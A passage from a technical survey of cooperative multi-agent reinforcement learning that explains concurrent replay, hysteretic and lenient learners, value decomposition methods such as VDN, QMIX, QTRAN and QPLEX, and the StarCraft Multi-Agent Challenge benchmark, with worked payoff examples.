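Old samples cause another problem when agents draw them separately. In Murphy's account of standard independent deep Q-learning, each agent has its own memory and samples its own random batches from it. Suppose two agents score only if both choose a₁ or both choose a₂, and their memories contain equal numbers of each kind of success. One agent may draw mostly a₁ successes while the other draws mostly a₂ successes. Each then moves towards an action that has scored before, but the two actions don't match. If each batch contains an odd number of successes, the two batches will have different majority actions half the time.

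Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, used this example to argue for concurrent replay. Each agent stores its own experience by episode number and time step. The agents agree on a random seed before training, so they always sample the same episodes and starting steps. Both agents in the example would then replay the same successes and tend towards the same action. They exchange no data during training, but they need the shared seed and memories of equal size. Amato places such methods in a grey area between decentralised training and CTDE.

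With concurrent replay, all agents learn from the same stored episode, but that episode can still be outdated.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also changed how they sampled training data for the recurrent network. The agents train on short stretches of an episode, and the only reward in the task comes on the last step. If every four-step stretch had to fit inside the episode, a step in the middle could appear in four different stretches but the last step in only one. The researchers therefore let stretches begin before the episode or run past its end, and left out the steps that fell outside it. This makes every step equally likely to appear in training, which they found especially important for learning quickly from a final reward.

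The remaining change was hysteretic learning. In a recurrent network, the learner computes the usual error for each step,

δ = r + γ max Q(oₜ₊₁, zₜ, a′) − Q(oₜ, zₜ₋₁, aₜ)

and adjusts the weights at the normal rate if δ is zero or positive. If δ is negative, it uses only a fraction β of that rate, usually between 0.2 and 0.4 in these experiments. (Here β is a fraction of the normal rate, so β = 1 gives an ordinary learner.)

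In the test task, two or three agents move on a square grid whose edges wrap around, and each must catch its own moving target without knowing which one that is. They receive a reward of 1 only if they all catch their targets on the same step. An agent always sees its own position, but on each step there is a chance, often 30%, that it sees none of the targets. One move in ten doesn't go where the agent intended. With three agents on a 4 × 4 grid, each has to be in one particular cell out of 16, so only one arrangement in 4,096, or 0.02%, earns the reward.

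An agent can thus do everything right and get nothing because its partner was exploring. Suppose that a good final move succeeds 20% of the time for this reason. An ordinary learner values it at 0.2. A hysteretic learner's estimate settles, on average, at

Q = p / ( p + β(1 − p) )

where p is the chance of success. With β = 0.2, this gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.16) = 0.56, so the good move keeps a clear lead over moves that never succeed. The estimate is too high for the team's current behaviour, and Omidshafiei and colleagues did find that their agents predicted higher returns than they received.

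They compared these agents with ordinary recurrent independent learners:

| Task | Ordinary learners | Hysteretic learners |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one shared target, always visible, 8 × 8 grid | Average return 0.05 | Average return 0.76 |
| Two agents, two targets, hidden 30% of the time, 5 × 5 grid | Unstable | Learned well |
| The same, 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 grids | Failed to learn | Learned well |
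| Three agents, three targets, hidden 10% of the time, 4 × 4 grid | Almost no reward | Learned to coordinate |

The discount factor was 0.95, so a return of 0.76 is roughly what a team would get by always capturing the target in five steps. On the 8 × 8 grid the target was always in view, so hidden information can't explain why the ordinary learners failed there. All of these agents also had memory, and the difference in results came from how they treated failures that were often their partners' fault.

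On a 6 × 6 grid, values of β from 0.1 to 0.6 all produced well-coordinated teams, and 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. None of the comparisons isolates concurrent replay, so how much it contributed to the success is unclear.

Sharing weights did not help the ordinary learners, although it had mattered most in the switch riddle. A likely reason is that shared weights make it easier to reach a common code, which the prisoners needed, but do not stop the hunters from being misled by each other's exploratory mistakes.

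### Lenient networks and random rewards

Hysteretic learning overvalues actions with random payoffs in deep networks, as it does in the climbing game. Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues demonstrated this in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with two agents that must pick up an object from opposite sides and carry it to a drop zone. The object moves only if both agents choose the same direction, and they are rewarded only on delivery. The agents see the whole grid, so the task tests coordination rather than the ability to cope with limited sight.

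In one version there are two drop zones. The first always pays 0.8. The second pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.76, so the first is slightly better. A hysteretic learner with β = 0.7 settles on a value for the second zone at which the upward and downward corrections cancel:

0.6 × (1 − Q) = 0.7 × 0.4 × (Q − 0.4)

This gives Q = 0.81, which is just above 0.8, so the learner prefers the wrong zone. To rank the zones correctly, β would have to be above 0.75, but Palmer and colleagues found that agents with β above 0.7 often failed to coordinate at all. No single value of β suited both parts of the task, and with β = 0.7 only 17 of 40 runs (42.5%) ended at the better zone.

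One of the two solutions they tried is to use a β near 0.9 for the last steps of an episode and a lower β for earlier steps. At 0.9, the second zone's value settles at 0.775, below the first zone's. This raised the success rate to 77.5%.

The other is the lenient deep Q-network. Like the lenient learners in the climbing game, it ignores many disappointing outcomes at first and fewer as it gains experience. Palmer and colleagues first used leniency to decide which experiences entered the replay memory, with poor results. They then stored every experience along with the degree of leniency at the time. When the learner later samples a disappointing experience, it uses that stored value to decide whether to learn from the experience. It therefore remains lenient towards old failures from a time of heavy exploration.

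A large task has too many states to keep a separate temperature for each, so the method can use a second network to group similar states. It also lowers temperatures faster near the end of an episode than near the start. The agents can then learn the average payoff of each drop zone while they are still lenient towards each other's mistakes on the way there.

Lenient agents with ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration chose the better zone in 75% of runs. When they also explored more in high-temperature states, they reached 100% with the best settings, but results varied with the settings. In tasks with fixed rewards, a well-chosen β did equally well and needed fewer steps. In preliminary runs that combined leniency with a memory favouring surprising samples, the agents consistently ended at the worse zone.

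Amato also describes likelihood Q-learning, which learns the whole range of returns an action can produce, not only their average. It makes smaller updates when an experience looks unlikely, since a partner's exploration may have caused it. Adding this to the hysteretic recurrent learner improved its results.

### When optimism makes no difference

These methods help most when a partner's mistake does serious harm. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where such mistakes usually do less harm. Pairs of vehicles choose radio channels and transmission power, and they share a reward for sending data quickly without interfering with one another. Each agent has only local information. Independent PPO adjusts its policy directly and trains on fresh data rather than a replay memory. The scores below are scaled so that random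 choices score 0 and a strong reference method scores 1.

| Agents | Independent DQN | Hysteretic DQN | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Hysteretic learning made almost no difference, because there was little for its optimism to correct. In a one-step version with four agents, Wang and colleagues found that the learners usually avoided the bad equilibria, and that the suboptimal ones they did reach averaged only 0.03 below the best.

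Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the growing gap between DQN and PPO: outdated replay samples and errors that spread from one value estimate to the next. Outdated samples are unlikely to be the main cause. Sixteen independent DQN agents that saw the full state scored 0.82 when they trained on one fixed arrangement of vehicles, even though their partners were changing as they do in any other training run. The score fell to 0.35 when a single policy had to handle thousands of arrangements. PPO also differs from DQN in more than its lack of a replay memory, and it trained on nearly seven times as many steps.

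### Doing without a replay memory

The marines without a replay memory did badly because they learned from one game at a time. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, get varied training data by running many games at once. Their parallelised Q-network (PQN) plays briefly in many copies of the environment, trains on the results and then discards them. A random sample from a large replay memory reflects an average of all the policies that filled it, whereas PQN's samples come from the current policy, including its exploratory actions.

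PQN has no target network either and relies on layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard range. Gallici and colleagues proved that layer normalisation, with a small penalty on large weights, makes learning converge if the network is wide enough. The proof assumes a fixed environment, so it does not cover partners that are also learning.

PQN does without a replay memory to make training faster. A large replay memory takes up most of the space on a graphics processor, and with 20 or more agents it can fill a typical 10-gigabyte one. In one test, adding a memory of a million experiences to PQN made training take about six times as long without changing the final score. For teams, discarding old data also removes samples collected with earlier versions of partners that have since changed. It suits recurrent networks too, because the learner never has to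 reconstruct a hidden state from an outdated policy.

Gallici and colleagues tested PQN on three multi-agent tasks. In a fast reimplementation of StarCraft battles, PQN did better than QMIX, a value-decomposition method with a replay memory. It learned to coordinate in the hardest battles in about 10 minutes, compared with an hour for QMIX. In a cooperative cooking game, PQN used a value-decomposition method and beat a replay-based version of the same method. In the two-player version of the card game Hanabi, it averaged 24 out of 25 points.

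All three teams learned a joint value as the sum of the agents' own values, so the results show that value-based teams can succeed without replay, but not that independent learners can. Even the cooking comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay, because PQN also has a different network and different training targets. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) uses the same combination, with an LSTM for memory, in a cooperative survival game. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) includes PQN among its baselines for teams of robots, and runs 256 simulated worlds in parallel instead of using replay memory.

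A robot learning in the real world has only one copy of its environment. PQN can run on a single copy, but it clearly benefits from more, and with only a few its experience lacks variety, the same problem that hurt the marines' learning. Replay therefore remains useful where no fast simulator exists, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still suggests fingerprints as a way to make it safer for teams.

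## Grid mazes and a two-step game: training one team value and splitting it among agents

The PQN teams that managed without a replay memory all learned one joint value, the sum of the agents' own values. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced that design for deep learners and tested it in three small maze games. Two agents share one team reward. Each sees only a 5 × 5 window of squares, reaching four squares ahead and two to either side. Each agent can step in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam that has no useful effect.

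- In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends of the map and each must reach a goal at the other end. The corridors are too narrow to pass in, so if the agents meet, one has to back out. The team scores 1 whenever an agent reaches its goal.
- In Fetch, both agents start on the same side and collect objects from the far side. The team scores 3 for a pick-up and 5 for bringing the object back. The agents do best by alternating, with one picking up while the other returns.
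- In Checkers, a wall of lemons separates the agents from some apples. The first agent earns the team 10 for an apple and −10 for a lemon, and the second earns 1 and −1. The second agent should therefore eat the lemons that are in the way and leave the apples to the first.

Switch and Fetch each come in three versions, with an open map, one corridor or two corridors, which makes seven tasks with Checkers.

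### Rewards for someone else's work

Suppose an agent in Fetch is walking along an empty corridor when its partner, out of sight, delivers an object, and both agents receive a reward of 5. An independent learner raises its value for walking along the corridor, although that didn't contribute to the reward. Sunehag and colleagues call this kind of reward a spurious reward. Tan's hunters avoided the problem because only those involved in a capture were rewarded. A recurrent network helps little, because the agent never observed the delivery, so its history doesn't include it.

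To try to avoid spurious rewards, the team can be treated as a single agent that sees both windows and picks both actions. With eight actions per player, that agent has 64 joint actions to choose from. Sunehag and colleagues found that such a learner often ended up with one active agent and one "lazy" one. They illustrate this with a two-player football team rewarded for goals. If one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average whenever the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

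### Adding up the agents' values

A value decomposition network (VDN) gives each agent its own recurrent value network, which takes only that agent's observations, and adds the outputs:

Qtot(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Training applies the usual Q-learning error to the sum. With more agents there are more terms, and the squared error is

( r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) )²

The learner then passes this one error back through the sum and adjusts all the networks at once.

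In the corridor example, ignoring later rewards, suppose the partner has already learned to value its delivery at 5, and the walking agent values its own step at 0. If the two learn independently, the walking agent's error is 5 − 0 = 5, so it raises its value for the corridor. In a VDN, the error is 5 − (0 + 5) = 0, so neither agent's value changes, because the partner's value already accounts for the reward.

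After training, the agents no longer need to be connected, and each chooses its actions using only its own network. Each term in the sum depends on only one agent's action, so the agents maximise the sum when each maximises its own term.

Only the sum of the agents' values is trained to match a target, so the separate values are not estimates of any particular reward. Adding 3 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 3 from all of the other's would not change the total or anyone's behaviour. The split can still be sensible. In a trained Fetch team, each agent's value rose mainly before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the reward had never indicated which agent earned it.

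The team value is exactly the sum of the agents' values if the reward consists of one part per agent and neither agent affects the other's part. This is only roughly true in the mazes, because an agent standing in a corridor can delay its partner.

### What the maze experiments found

Sunehag and colleagues ran each design ten times on every task, for 50,000 episodes per run. All the designs had an LSTM, a replay memory and a target network, so memory does not explain the differences in their results. Even without further additions, designs with individual networks and value decomposition clearly did better overall than the independent learners and the fully centralised design.

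The fully centralised 64-action learner saw both windows even while acting, so its poor results must come from difficulty in learning rather than missing information. Another design also saw both windows but gave each agent its own values and added them. It did better than the centralised learner and the independent learners, but worse than the designs in which each agent's value depended on its own window. Splitting the value by action therefore helped, and splitting the input as well helped more.

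Value decomposition alone did not prevent laziness. In Fetch with one corridor, one of the VDN agents was still lazy when they had separate weights. Sharing weights largely solved this, because once the network learns from one agent's experience how to fetch, the other agent can fetch too. Agents that shared weights and also received their own ID number as an input learned the task perfectly. The ID number also helped in Switch, where the agents benefit from behaving differently, for example by having one always give way.

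Sharing weights between agents hurt performance in Checkers. The same apple is worth ten times as much to the team when the first agent eats it, so a single network has to produce values on two very different scales. Designs that let the agents' networks exchange signals did well on this task, but they require the agents to communicate while acting.

### The two-step game

The mazes show that a summed value can work well, but not what it leaves out. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a game for that purpose which is small enough to work through by hand. Both agents see the full state. On the first step, agent 1 chooses a branch and agent 2's action has no effect. On the second step, both act and receive a team reward. In the first branch the reward is 7 whatever they do. In the second it depends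 on both actions:

| Second branch | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to take the second branch and have both agents play B, for a payoff of 8. B is better there for each agent whatever the other does, so the difficulty is giving the branch a high enough value on the first step.

Suppose all actions are random during training. In the second branch, an independent learner averages over its partner's actions and estimates a value of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for A and (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5 for B. The estimate for B is correctly higher, but it values the branch at only 4.5, so agent 1 takes the first branch and the team gets 7.

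VDN has to fit the table with a sum of one number per agent. When all four cells count equally, the best such fit is the cell's row average plus its column average minus the overall average, which is 2.5:

- (A, A): 0.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1.5
- (A, B) and (B, A): 0.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.5
- (B, B): 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5

The trained VDN came close to this, with values of −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51. It too found the best joint action in the branch but undervalued it. Because 6.51 is less than 7, it also took the first branch.

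Rashid and colleagues' method, QMIX, learned values of 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 8.00. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first-step values were 6.93 for the first branch and 7.92 for the second, so QMIX correctly chose the second branch and scored 8.

### Why random training matters

Rashid and colleagues kept the exploration rate at 1 throughout training, so every joint action came up equally often for every learner. Any wrong value must therefore come from limits on what the learner can represent, rather than from a lack of experience. The game isolates the effect of representation, but its results are a poor guide to ordinary training, in which exploration declines.

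Let q be the probability that an agent plays B in the second branch. An independent learner values B at

8q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 7q

which exceeds 7 once q is above 86%. With epsilon-greedy exploration and two actions, q is 1 − ε/2, so agent 1 would switch to the second branch when ε fell below about 29%. The best additive fit for (B, B) is

8 − 6(1 − q)²

which exceeds 7 once q is above 59%, or when ε falls below about 82%. On a typical schedule that ends at 5%, both learners would eventually choose the branch worth 8, if they trained on fresh experience. VDN would get there much earlier.

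When the agents explore independently, the best additive fit to a single payoff table gives each action its average payoff minus a constant. VDN therefore ranks an agent's actions in that table exactly as an independent learner would. In the climbing game with random play, it would also lead both agents to c. It would overvalue (c, c) at 8.8 and value (a, a) at −9.2, although the true payoff for (a, a) is 11.

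VDN helps when the partner's history explains a reward, as in the Fetch corridor, and it gives better value estimates to pass back to earlier steps. It does not prevent overgeneralisation, because it adds the agents' values together, so an agent's estimated gain from choosing one action over another is the same whatever the partner does.

### How QMIX combines the values

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into Qtot. Each agent has a recurrent network, as in VDN, which takes its latest observation and last action. Training reduces the same squared error as before, and afterwards the agents keep only their own networks.

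The only restriction on the mixing network is that its weights can't be negative. This means Qtot never falls when one agent's value rises, a property called monotonicity, and it lets the agents choose their actions separately. If they start from any joint action and switch one at a time to the action each values most, no switch lowers an agent's value, so none lowers Qtot. Because this is true from every starting point, no joint action has a higher Qtot than the one they end with.

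Five agents with ten actions each can therefore find the best joint action by comparing 5 × 10 = 50 values instead of 100,000. QMIX makes this comparison at every training update, as well as when the agents act.

The second branch of the two-step game shows how a monotonic mixture can do more than a sum. Let each agent value A at 0 and B at 1, and let the mixing function be

f(x, y) = x + y + 6 max(0, x + y − 1)

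This gives 0 when both play A, 1 when only one plays B, and 2 + 6 = 8 when both play B. All the weights on the agents' values are positive. The bend in the function makes the value of 8 possible, because different weights alone would still give a sum, which can reach only 6.5 here.

During training, QMIX also feeds the full state to separate networks, called hypernetworks, which produce the mixing network's weights. Taking the absolute values of these weights keeps them non-negative, so the state can change how the agents' values combine without breaking monotonicity. If the state were an ordinary input to the mixing network, the non-negative weights would prevent Qtot from falling when any number in the state rose, but a rise in an enemy's health, for example, should be able to lower it.

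Rashid and colleagues also compared the methods on random payoff tables for two to four agents with two to four actions each, where the highest payoff was always 10. When agents chose actions completely at random during training, QMIX's estimate of the maximum was much closer to 10 than VDN's. QMIX also did better than VDN and independent learners in StarCraft battles.

### The consistency condition

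VDN and QMIX both make sure that the agents' separate best actions form the team's best joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition Individual-Global-Max (IGM):

argmax Qtot(h, a) = ( argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

Here argmax means the action, or joint action, with the highest value. A sum satisfies the condition, as does any monotonic mixture, but Son and colleagues point out that other combinations can too.

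The condition requires only that the agents' choices agree with the learned team value, which can still be wrong. In the two-step game, for example, VDN satisfies the condition but earns only 7.

Monotonicity rules out any table in which an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what its partner does at the same moment. A small change to the second branch is enough:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
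|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

Agent 1 should now play A if agent 2 plays A, and B if agent 2 plays B. QMIX has to rank the same action first in both cases. Its best fit, with all cells weighted equally, is 8 for (B, B) and 4/3 for each of the others. Those three values are wrong, but this does no harm because the best joint action and its value are both right.

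A table from Son and colleagues' work causes more trouble. It resembles a milder climbing game:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays c | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Against a random partner, action *a* averages −5.33 and the other two actions average −4, so independent learners avoid *a*. *QPLEX* (2020) reports the values that trained networks learned for this table. VDN's values along the top row were −6.2, −4.9 and −4.9, as the additive formula predicts, and QMIX's were −8.0 in all three cells. Neither method chose the joint action worth 8.

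Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, attribute the failure to training that weights all nine joint actions equally. To rank (a, a) first, a monotonic table must value the cells worth −12 at least as highly as those worth 0. They argue that the resulting errors outweigh the benefit of getting one cell right.

QMIX learned the wrong best action here, although a monotonic table with the right one fits the payoffs better. That table has 8 in the best cell and −6 in the other eight, so its total squared error is 8 × 6² = 288. The best monotonic table that ranks action a last for both agents has −8 in the top row and left column and 0 elsewhere, which matches the −8.0 that QMIX learned. Its error is 16² + 4 × 4² = 320. Training probably missed the better table because a looks worst on average at the start. If the best payoff were 6 instead of 8, the wrong table would fit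 better, with an error of 259 against 288, and even perfect training would choose the wrong action.

### Three ways around the restriction

**Weighted QMIX** keeps the monotonic mixture but gives less weight to errors on poor joint actions. In the version with a best payoff of 6, if errors in the other eight cells get a tenth of their original weight, the correct table becomes the better fit. Its error falls from 288 to 28.8, while the wrong table's error falls only from 259 to 213, because most of it comes from the best cell.

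In a real task, the best joint action is unknown. Weighted QMIX therefore trains a second team network without the monotonic restriction. The agents' own values determine a joint action, and the second network estimates its value for the training targets. One weighting scheme gives a sample full weight when the current team value is below its target, and a smaller weight α otherwise.

This resembles hysteretic learning, applied to the team's value instead of each agent's, and random rewards presumably cause the same errors. Rashid and colleagues proved that a small enough α always leads to the right joint action, but they assumed that every agent sees the full state and that the learner fits the value of every joint action exactly. In their experiments, weighted QMIX solved a predator–prey task that ordinary QMIX could not.

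**QTRAN** trains an unrestricted network for the true team value Q and a separate sum of the agents' values. The sum doesn't have to equal Q everywhere. With a correction term V that doesn't depend on the actions, the requirement is

Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) − Q(h, a) + V(h) = 0 for the agents' own best actions, and ≥ 0 for all others

In the table above, suppose each agent values a at 4 and its other actions at 0, with V = 0. The sum is 8 for (a, a), which equals the true payoff. It is 4 where the true payoff is −12, and 0 where the true payoff is 0. The sum is highest at (a, a) and never below the true payoff, so no joint action has a higher payoff than (a, a), and both agents correctly choose a. The sum has to be exact only for the best joint action, so even a plain sum can lead the agents to it.

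Training uses one loss for the accuracy of Q and two that penalise violations of the requirement. These two losses encourage the networks to meet the requirement but don't guarantee it, whereas QMIX's weights enforce its restriction exactly. Son and colleagues found that QTRAN's advantage over VDN and QMIX grew as the penalties for failing to cooperate became larger. But training with these losses works poorly in more complex tasks, as Rashid and colleagues found in StarCraft.

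Son and colleagues aimed for QTRAN to cover every task in which agents' separate choices can form the best joint action. Amato (2024) writes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that their proofs show that QTRAN's requirement implies IGM, but not that QTRAN can represent every team value that satisfies IGM.

**QPLEX** does have such a proof. It splits each agent's value into two parts. Vᵢ is the value of the agent's best action, and the advantage Aᵢ is the difference between the chosen action's value and that best value. The advantage is therefore 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The team value is

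Q(h, a) = Σ Vᵢ(hᵢ) + Σ λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

The multipliers λᵢ must be positive, so any departure from the agents' best actions lowers the team value. But they can be different for every joint action, and this gives QPLEX its flexibility. (The full method also rescales each agent's Vᵢ and Aᵢ first.)

With the same agent values of 4, 0 and 0, the first sum is 8 and the advantages are 0, −4 and −4. If only one agent switches from action a, a multiplier of 5 gives 8 − 5 × 4 = −12. If both switch, multipliers of 1 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. These values reproduce the payoff table exactly. The trained network nearly matched it, with 8.0 for the best cell, between −12.1 and −12.2 for the −12 cells, and 0 for the rest. QTRAN's unrestricted network was just as accurate.

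Amato counts QPLEX among the best-performing CTDE methods, but its design is complicated. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the same range of team values more simply by adding a correction to VDN or QMIX. The corrected versions used smaller mixing networks and matched or beat QPLEX on StarCraft and cooking tasks. The paper leaves open whether value decomposition is the best approach to decentralised control. One alternative is to use a centralised evaluator to teach independent networks.

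### Removing the restriction altogether

A mixing network with no restriction could fit any payoff table, but the agents' own values might then be useless. For example, the network could invert each agent's values, so that it predicted the team's rewards perfectly while each agent ranked its worst action first.

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, found that this depends on how the agents explore. With uniformly random actions, unrestricted QMIX does fail to find the best joint action. With epsilon-greedy exploration, it recovered two difficult payoff tables correctly. The first is the table above with 12 in place of 8. In the second, a safe action makes it tempting to settle for slightly less:

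| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary QMIX reached only 10. In the unrestricted version, both agents' values were about 6 for A, 2 for C and −4 for B.

Hu and colleagues offer a proof that near-greedy exploration drives the learner away from solutions in which the agents' choices disagree with the team value. The proof can't be right as it stands. They describe these solutions as saddle points, from which the training error could fall further, but they consider only solutions whose error is already zero. The error is a weighted sum of squares, so it can't fall below zero, and the experimental result needs another explanation.

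On three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs each, the unrestricted method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN. In these tests it also used different training targets and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lack of a restriction contributed. Earlier studies judged these methods under fully random training, but the payoff tables show that failure under those conditions may be a poor guide to how a method performs with the exploration people normally use.

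### Using the full state when agents cannot see it

Most of the theory behind these methods assumes that the team value depends on the agents' histories, but in practice QMIX, weighted QMIX and QPLEX also use the true state during training. This could go wrong in the earlier rescue example if both rescuers hear a signal from the left but the victim is behind the right-hand door. A team value that includes the state should rank "both enter right" first, but the rescuers can't know the victim is there, and with those signals they should both enter left.

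A value based on the state therefore can't always be split into values based on histories, as *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. QMIX can't represent the correct payoffs in this example because, in every state, its team value must be highest for the joint action that the agents would pick from their own histories.

Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this limitation also prevents the state from misleading QMIX's agents. For any pair of histories, the same joint action has the highest value in every state, so it also has the highest average value over the states the team might be in. The state can raise or lower the estimates, but it can't lead the agents to count on information they won't have. The paper proves that using the state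 adds no bias to QMIX or QPLEX beyond what these methods already have.

The same argument doesn't work for weighted QMIX, whose second network has no such restriction, and the original proof assumes that agents see the state. Weighted QMIX could go wrong in the rescue example, where rescuers who follow conflicting signals split up and score −20. The optimistic weighting would give this outcome little weight, as if it were an avoidable mistake, although the rescuers can avoid it only by ignoring their signals. The team would then overvalue following the signals, as independent learners do.

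The proof that QPLEX can represent every suitable team value requires multipliers that depend on all the agents' histories. In standard implementations, the multipliers depend on the state instead, which under partial observability doesn't contain everything in those histories. These implementations therefore lose the ability to represent every suitable team value, which was QPLEX's main theoretical advantage.

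DuelMIX, a method by Marchesini and colleagues, restores this property by including the joint history. It also learns each agent's Vᵢ and Aᵢ separately instead of deriving both from one value. They tested it on a box-pushing task in which two agents see only the cell in front of them. Either agent can push a small box, but the large one needs both. With the earlier methods, the agents wandered until one of them pushed a small box to the goal. With DuelMIX, they did better, going straight to small boxes and pushing them at the same time, but they still didn't make the joint push that the task was designed to require.

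They also tested whether the state is useful to the mixing network in the first place, by replacing it with random noise or a row of zeros. These are the average returns in one simplified StarCraft battle, after tuning the settings:

| Input in place of the state | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Random noise | 14.5 ± 1.4 | 18.0 ± 0.6 |
| Zeros | 14.7 ± 0.1 | 18.3 ± 0.8 |

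QMIX did slightly worse without the state, and QPLEX did no worse and perhaps better. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that noise in the mixing network may encourage exploration, but that can't explain the result with zeros, which contain no noise. The table covers only one battle, and Rashid and colleagues found in their StarCraft tests that QMIX needed the state to do well consistently. Still, when a method with access to the full state beats independent learners, the state may not be the reason. Even with zeros in its place, the agents train on a shared error, which alone removes many of the spurious rewards that independent learners face.

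## The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge: the standard comparison and its weaknesses

The battles in which QMIX needed the full state come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), probably the most popular benchmark for centralised training with decentralised execution. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced it in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) because cooperative learning had no shared test comparable to the Atari games for single agents. SMAC uses short battles from *StarCraft II* and leaves out the rest of the game, such as gathering resources and constructing buildings. Each agent controls one unit, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy units and sends them to attack at the start. The team wins if it kills every enemy within a time limit.

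An agent sees only what is within a distance of nine from its unit, and it can shoot at enemies within a distance of six. It receives the height and walkability of the ground at eight surrounding points, and the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every living unit in view. Because dead units are left out, the agent can't distinguish a dead teammate from one that is out of sight.

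Agents also see the last action of every teammate in view, so SMAC doesn't hide partners' actions as fully as the climbing game does. If a teammate has just fired at an enemy, an agent can guess that the teammate will fire at that enemy again, and join in. But the agent can't see the teammate's current action, so its values still average over the actions that partners might be taking.

Each agent has six basic actions (four moves, stopping, and a "do nothing" that only dead units use) and one attack action per enemy, which makes seven actions against one enemy and 70 against 64. The designers switched off the units' automatic return fire, so agents have to learn to fire back. By default, the team receives a reward for damaging and killing enemies, with a bonus for winning.

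The usual score is the win rate. Every 10,000 steps, the experimenters pause training and play 32 games without exploration. They run the whole experiment five times independently and take the median. For a team that wins half the time, the win rate from a single 32-game test has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

### The original comparison

Rashid and colleagues ran independent Q-learning (IQL), VDN, QMIX and COMA on all 14 SMAC maps. COMA trains each agent's policy directly, using a centralised evaluator that estimates how much the agent's chosen action contributed compared with its alternatives. They also tested a simple script that ignores the limits on sight and has the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it dies, then move on to the next.

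All the Q-learners used a recurrent network with a GRU and a replay memory of 5,000 episodes. Their agents also shared weights and each received an agent number, so "IQL" here includes a mild form of centralised training. The map names list the units. For example, 3s5z has three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range.

| Map | Team against enemy | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Script |
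|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 against 1 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 5 against 5 | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3s5z | 8 against 8 | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 against 9 | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 against 11 | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 against 64 | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 against 24 | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 against 6 | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
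| 3s_vs_5z | 3 against 5 | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 against 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 against 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 against 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 10 against 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| corridor | 6 against 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the learners, each number is the highest median win rate among the about 25 tests in the last 250,000 training steps. Because the results are noisy, picking the highest overstates their win rates. If all five runs had a true win rate of 50%, the reported figure would average nearly 60%. The bias is much smaller near 0 and 100%, and it cannot explain gaps as large as the one on 3s5z.

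The averages over all the maps are 31% for IQL, 53% for VDN and 65% for QMIX. VDN closes about two thirds of the gap between IQL and QMIX, although it never uses the full state. Most of QMIX's advantage over IQL therefore came from training the agents on one shared error.

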